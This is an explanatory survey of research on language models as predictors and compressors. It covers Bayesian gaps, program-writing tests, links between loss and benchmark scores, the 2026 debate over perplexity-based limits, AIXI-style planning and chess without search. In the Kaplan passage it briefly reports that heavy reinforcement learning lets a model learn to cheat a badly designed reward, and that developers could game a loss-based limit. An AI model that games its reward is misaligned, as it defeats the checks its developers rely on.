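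Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, convert the violations into bits. Suppose that b is the exact Bayesian prediction, which does not depend on the order of the examples, and q_g is the model's prediction when it reads them in order g. Averaging over orders gives

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g) \;=\; D_{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

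where q̄ is the model's average prediction over all orders. J is the number of extra bits the model uses because it reads the examples in one particular order. A model can fail the exact test and still have a small J.

For two Qwen2.5 models, the total gap was small on simple sources. After 256 coin flips, the 7-billion-parameter model used 0.020 bits per flip more than the exact Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter model used 0.011 more. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits per symbol. Chlon and colleagues mixed a 1% share of equal probabilities into the models' predictions to prevent extreme losses. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, especially after few examples.

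The larger model's gap is about half the smaller one's, which fits the argument from scale, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. Both gaps are large relative to the exact predictor's own loss. After 256 flips, the exact predictor loses only about 0.003 bits per flip compared with someone who knows the coin's bias, and the models' extra loss is about four to seven times that. If the gap stayed at 0.011 bits per flip, it would add 11 bits over the next 1,000 flips, while the exact predictor's loss from not knowing the bias would grow by only about one bit.

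These results are compatible with the large shortfalls on digit streams because the two tests measure different things. Chlon and colleagues report an average gap at a single step, after a long context. Zenil and colleagues add up the losses over the worst stream they tried, starting with the first digit. A model could lose 36 bits on the early digits, when the context is too short to show what kind of sequence it is, and then predict the rest almost perfectly.

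### Asking a model to write the program

The tests above all infer a model's hypotheses from its predictions. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which the model must state its hypothesis as a program. Given a list of numbers, the model must write the shortest program that prints it. The answer is checked by running the program, so a model can't succeed by sounding plausible.

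One example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, made up mostly of stretches such as 110, 113, 116 and so on. Gzip makes it longer. A language model with an arithmetic coder needs 416 bits, partly because it predicts poorly each time one stretch ends and another begins. A program that describes each stretch by its start, end and step needs 320 bits.

The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program. The synthetic sequences came from random programs in a small language for combining lists. Yoran and colleagues trained the SeqCoder model on a million such programs and their outputs.

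| Model | 8-bit audio | DNA | Wikipedia text | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 10.1 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

Larger models were usually more accurate, but accuracy on the natural data mostly measures how carefully a model copies its input. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs written by GPT-4o and the largest Llama, and found that over 95% of the programs for natural data just contained the input. The general models' correct programs were longer on average than the gzip file of the same data, and GPT-4o's were 33% to 94% longer. On synthetic data, only about 20% of the sampled programs repeated the input, so the models found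 some of the patterns.

Failure on natural data is hard to interpret because nobody knows how short the best programs are. A 128-byte piece of audio may be mostly noise, which any program would have to store. The synthetic sequences don't have this problem, since many of them have short programs, and GPT-4o still failed on more than half.

SeqCoder shows that a fairly small network can learn to find programs when its training data contains them. Its correct programs for synthetic data were 44% shorter than the gzip files. Yet it almost never reproduced a natural sequence, even by copying it. Yoran and colleagues found that more synthetic training helped only on short pieces of audio. The Wikipedia transformers showed the same dependence on training data when they were used to compress images.

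The general models in the test date from 2024, and they mostly had to write each program in one attempt. Showing SeqCoder the result of each line as it wrote raised its accuracy on audio only from 6.5% to 8.7%, and lowered it on synthetic data. But its training examples contained only correct programs, so it had never learned to repair a mistake. An agent that can run a program, compare the output with the target and try again has a much better chance of finding a short program, and these scores do not measure that ability.

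## Does better prediction make a more intelligent agent?

The last step in the argument from scale is that planning with a nearly universal predictor produces a general agent. This requires that models with lower log-loss also be more capable, and that something turn their predictions into good actions. The evidence that lower loss goes with greater capability comes mainly from benchmark scores. The support for turning predictions into good actions is mostly theoretical, with chess as one well-studied practical example.

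### Loss and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they also measured how many bits per character the models needed to encode related text, such as web pages for knowledge and Python code for coding. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line, which would have a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.881 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, −0.951 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and −0.890 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On each coding benchmark it was between −0.9 and −1.

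The strength of the correlation depends on which text is compressed. MMLU draws heavily on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with compression strengthened to −0.930 when Huang and colleagues used textbooks instead of web pages.

A correlation of −0.95 means that compression accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores among these models. The models also differ in size and training compute, which improve both compression and scores, so the correlation doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lower their loss mostly by learning surface features of text that are useless for answering questions.

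*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later tested code models on more programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line. On this curve, each halving of the bits per character raises the score by the same number of points. The straight line may be a short section of the curve.

A model with lower loss can also be less accurate. Suppose two models answer 100 two-option questions. Model A gives the right option a probability of 0.55 every time, so it is always correct, with an average log-loss of 0.86 bits. Model B gives the right option 0.99 on 90 questions and 0.01 on the other ten, so it is 90% accurate, with a lower average log-loss of 0.68 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) concludes that a model that becomes more confident has a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

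They also prove that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low loss, because a decisive mistake can add little to the average.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other methods in modern AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. Pachocki proposed that AI developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which is 2^L for a model with an average log-loss of L bits per token. A loss of one bit per token gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

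He also proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

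*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times faster.

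Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, but he adds that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which earlier abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Scaling laws can forecast the loss itself, but no theory yet predicts what a model with a loss of 0.76 can do.

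### What the loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that the main one is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

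The table shows some of the figures, as listed in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
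| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

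These comparisons show that loss is an incomplete measure of a finished system, but they don't contradict the claim that better predictors make better starting points. Anthropic's 2026 models mostly improved in loss and score together, although an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve without any fall in loss. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 points per year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress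 (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Release date stands in for everything else that improved over time, so the estimate can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of, say, better use of computation at run time. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or would hold if a limit on perplexity forced developers to put all their effort into later training.

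Loss per token is also hard to compare between models because it depends on how each one splits text into tokens. If two models both compress a passage to 1,000 bits, one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss of five bits per token, while one that splits it into 250 has a loss of four. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Measuring loss in bits per character avoids this problem.

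Developers could also make a loss look worse without making the product worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z. Kaplan's more realistic examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. He also argues that a limit that applied only to pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to cheat if the reward is badly designed.

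OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but the capability index did not rise as sharply, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One concern is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code. Ivanov's results were about the same on web text, code and other data, which suggests that this concern matters little.

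### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A high benchmark score doesn't show what a model has learned about the process behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the positions of planets in new ones very accurately. Then they trained it a little more to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that already relied on the law should have needed little extra training.

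The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, but the formulas they found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and little else.

How much this counts against the compression account depends on what a short description of the data would look like. An orbit can be continued without Newton's law by describing it as one of Kepler's ellipses, which takes about as many numbers as the starting position and velocity that Newton's law requires. Newton's law saves many bits only when the same data also include falling objects, tides and comets, so learning it would do little to improve a good compressor trained only on orbits. The changing formulas are a more serious problem because they don't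 match Kepler's description either. However, they came from the retrained model's force estimates, not its original predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that small changes to the set-up decide the outcome. They had the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of discrete values, and added noise to its inputs during training so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits. When they kept the same objective but restricted the model to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a long curve, and its internal activations came to represent forces. This supports the critics' point that low loss doesn't determine what a model learns, but it also shows that an ordinary transformer can find the more general law when its design favours it.

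*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a work of philosophy, compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress information, but only Brahe's compression makes the heavens more intelligible, and the difference is in what each can predict with it. On this view, every compressor is sensitive to some structure, which may be in the world or only in the notation. A language model's loss combines both kinds, since it measures how well the model predicts spelling and physics in the same bits.

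### What AIXI adds to the Solomonoff predictor

The Solomonoff predictor outputs probabilities but does not rank outcomes by desirability. AIXI adds rewards, which provide that ranking, and a search over its own future actions. It explores as a result of that search.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. With one pull left, A is better, because B's expected payment is 0.5. With ten pulls left, the agent can try B and switch to A if it pays nothing. This is worth

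$$0.5\times 10 \;+\; 0.5\times(0 + 9\times 0.6) \;=\; 7.7$$

on average, compared with 6 for always pulling A. AIXI tries B because its search includes what it would do after learning the result. The same calculation explains why AIXI explores too little under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, since expecting endless punishment makes B look like a bad investment.

Better predictions do lead to better plans under one condition. Suppose that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Write V(π) for the true expected reward of a policy π, and V̂(π) for the expected reward that the agent's model predicts. If the two differ by at most δ for every policy the agent might follow, then the policy π̂ that looks best in the model is nearly as good as the truly best policy π\*:

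$$V(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat V(\pi^*)+\delta \;\le\; \hat V(\hat\pi)+\delta \;\le\; V(\hat\pi)+2\delta$$

A small KL divergence guarantees a small δ. If the model's predictions under each policy diverge from the truth by at most 0.01 bits over the whole episode, δ is at most 0.06 and the agent loses at most 0.12.

The condition covers every policy, including those nobody followed when the data were recorded, but pretraining lowers the loss only on behaviour in the data. A model trained on recordings of careful drivers could predict traffic almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what happens when a car enters a bend at twice the speed limit. Planning makes such errors worse, because a search for the highest predicted reward also finds actions whose predicted reward is mistakenly high.

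### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A different problem arises when a predictor trained on other people's actions starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe it in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). A medical example shows how it works. Half of all infections in a clinic are bacterial. The doctors see a test result that their written notes leave out, and they prescribe an antibiotic in 90% of bacterial cases and 10% of viral ones. A model trained on the notes learns that an antibiotic follows half the time, so on a new patient it writes "antibiotic" with probability 0.5. Suppose it does. It then treats the prescription like any other text in its context and applies Bayes' rule:

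$$P(\text{bacterial}\mid\text{antibiotic}) \;=\; \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1} \;=\; 0.9$$

This would be correct if a doctor had written the prescription. But the model didn't have the test result, so the true probability is still 50%. The model now assigns 90% probability to a diagnosis because of its own random choice. If it had to choose again for the same patient, it would prescribe the antibiotic with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Lower log-loss on the notes can't fix this, because the model already matches their distribution exactly.

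The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which can change what happens next but aren't evidence about what was already true. AIXI does this automatically because its formula treats actions as inputs to the environment programs, not as data the programs must reproduce. An ordinary language model has no such separation, since its own tokens enter the context the same way as any other tokens.

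Ortega and colleagues show that training can supply the distinction. The learner acts, and at each step an expert indicates the right action. The learner's own choices appear in its context, but the loss depends on the expert's answers, so the network learns that its own choices carry no hidden information. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because a model that becomes confident for no reason makes worse decisions and receives less reward.

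An agent's own choice is sometimes evidence of what another agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator scores 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention defects, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that the other player runs a similar program and will make the same choice. If it counts its choice as evidence, it cooperates, because the expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting.

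*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, as part of one universe. Standard AIXI is separate from its environment and considers only computable environments. Because AIXI itself isn't computable, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI. Embedded agents can form consistent predictions of one another, which allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve. Treating one's own actions as evidence can therefore be a delusion or an advantage, depending on why the actions are correlated with the world, and the log-loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

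### Moving the planning into the predictor

Veness, Ng and colleagues built an early working approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over all programs with Context Tree Weighting, the exact mixture over variable-order Markov sources. Instead of searching exhaustively, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. Without knowing any rules in advance, the agent learned noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze, though its Pac-Man play remained well short of the best possible. The agent shows that a predictor and a planner can work together as the theory describes, but its predictor can learn only patterns that depend on recent history, and its search has to start again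 at every step.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that moves more of the planning into the predictor. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion action sequences, before counting the environment's replies. Self-AIXI avoids searching through all of them by predicting its own future behaviour. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice becomes new data about its own behaviour, so its later predictions take into account any improvement on what it would otherwise have done. Catt and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and reaches the same maximum Legg–Hutter score.

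*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that uses universal induction to predict *returns*, the total future reward that follows each action, rather than what the environment will do. It chooses the action with the highest predicted return. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of returns.

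Neither agent is computable, and the theorems don't specify how long learning takes. They do show that the distinction between predicting and planning depends partly on what an agent predicts. But both agents predict rewards or their own improving behaviour, while pretraining mostly trains a model to predict text written by people who had other aims.

### Chess without search

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) shows how this works in a real network. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games. This produced about 15 billion estimates and took roughly 24 years of engine time. A transformer with 270 million weights then learned to predict the estimates by minimising log-loss. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking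 ahead.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among chess programs it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,706 for Stockfish at the same 50 milliseconds per move. The network's two ratings can't be compared with each other because they come from games against different opponents. The 407-point gap in the tournament means that the network would score only about 9% of the points against Stockfish. The network solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.1%.

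Prediction can therefore replace a great deal of planning during play. But Stockfish still had to search before training to produce the targets. A network trained on the same games with the players' own moves as targets would have learned to predict those moves, including the mistakes.

The remaining gap also shows the limits of a fixed amount of computation per move. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect whether a move will repeat an earlier one and produce a draw. When several moves all look winning, it may switch between plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to settle some of these cases. Search would help with both problems, and it could also find a surprising sacrifice whose value becomes clear only several moves later.

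### How much of current ability comes from pretraining?

Developers now add a lot to the pretrained predictor. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining to using large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Models also use computation after training, when they write out long chains of reasoning or run in large groups. Genewein and colleagues argue that larger compute budgets for both could help unlock new abilities.

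In pretraining, every token provides information to the network. A reward in reinforcement learning that only records success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt, or 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens. But that bit is about whether the model reached the goal, while most of the information in web text is about other things, such as an author's choice of words. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining to make success likely enough that some attempts earn a reward, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

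Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's loss curve that the balance between pretraining and later training has shifted twice. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so he attributes OpenAI's progress over those almost three years largely to later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. More compute may not be the main reason for such gains. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

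The proofs of famous open problems in 2026 depended on several of these ingredients. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). That is about a century of work for a single agent. A computer could check the result, so the agents could discard failed attempts, which a predictor alone cannot do.

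The contributions to such a proof multiply, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage is due to pretraining. Suppose a plain pretrained model finds a proof once in a million attempts. If better pretraining multiplies the chance of success by ten, and reinforcement learning multiplies it by another hundred, the system needs about 1,000 attempts on average. It would need 10,000 without the better pretraining and 100,000 without the reinforcement learning. Without a way to check the attempts, nobody could tell which one had worked.
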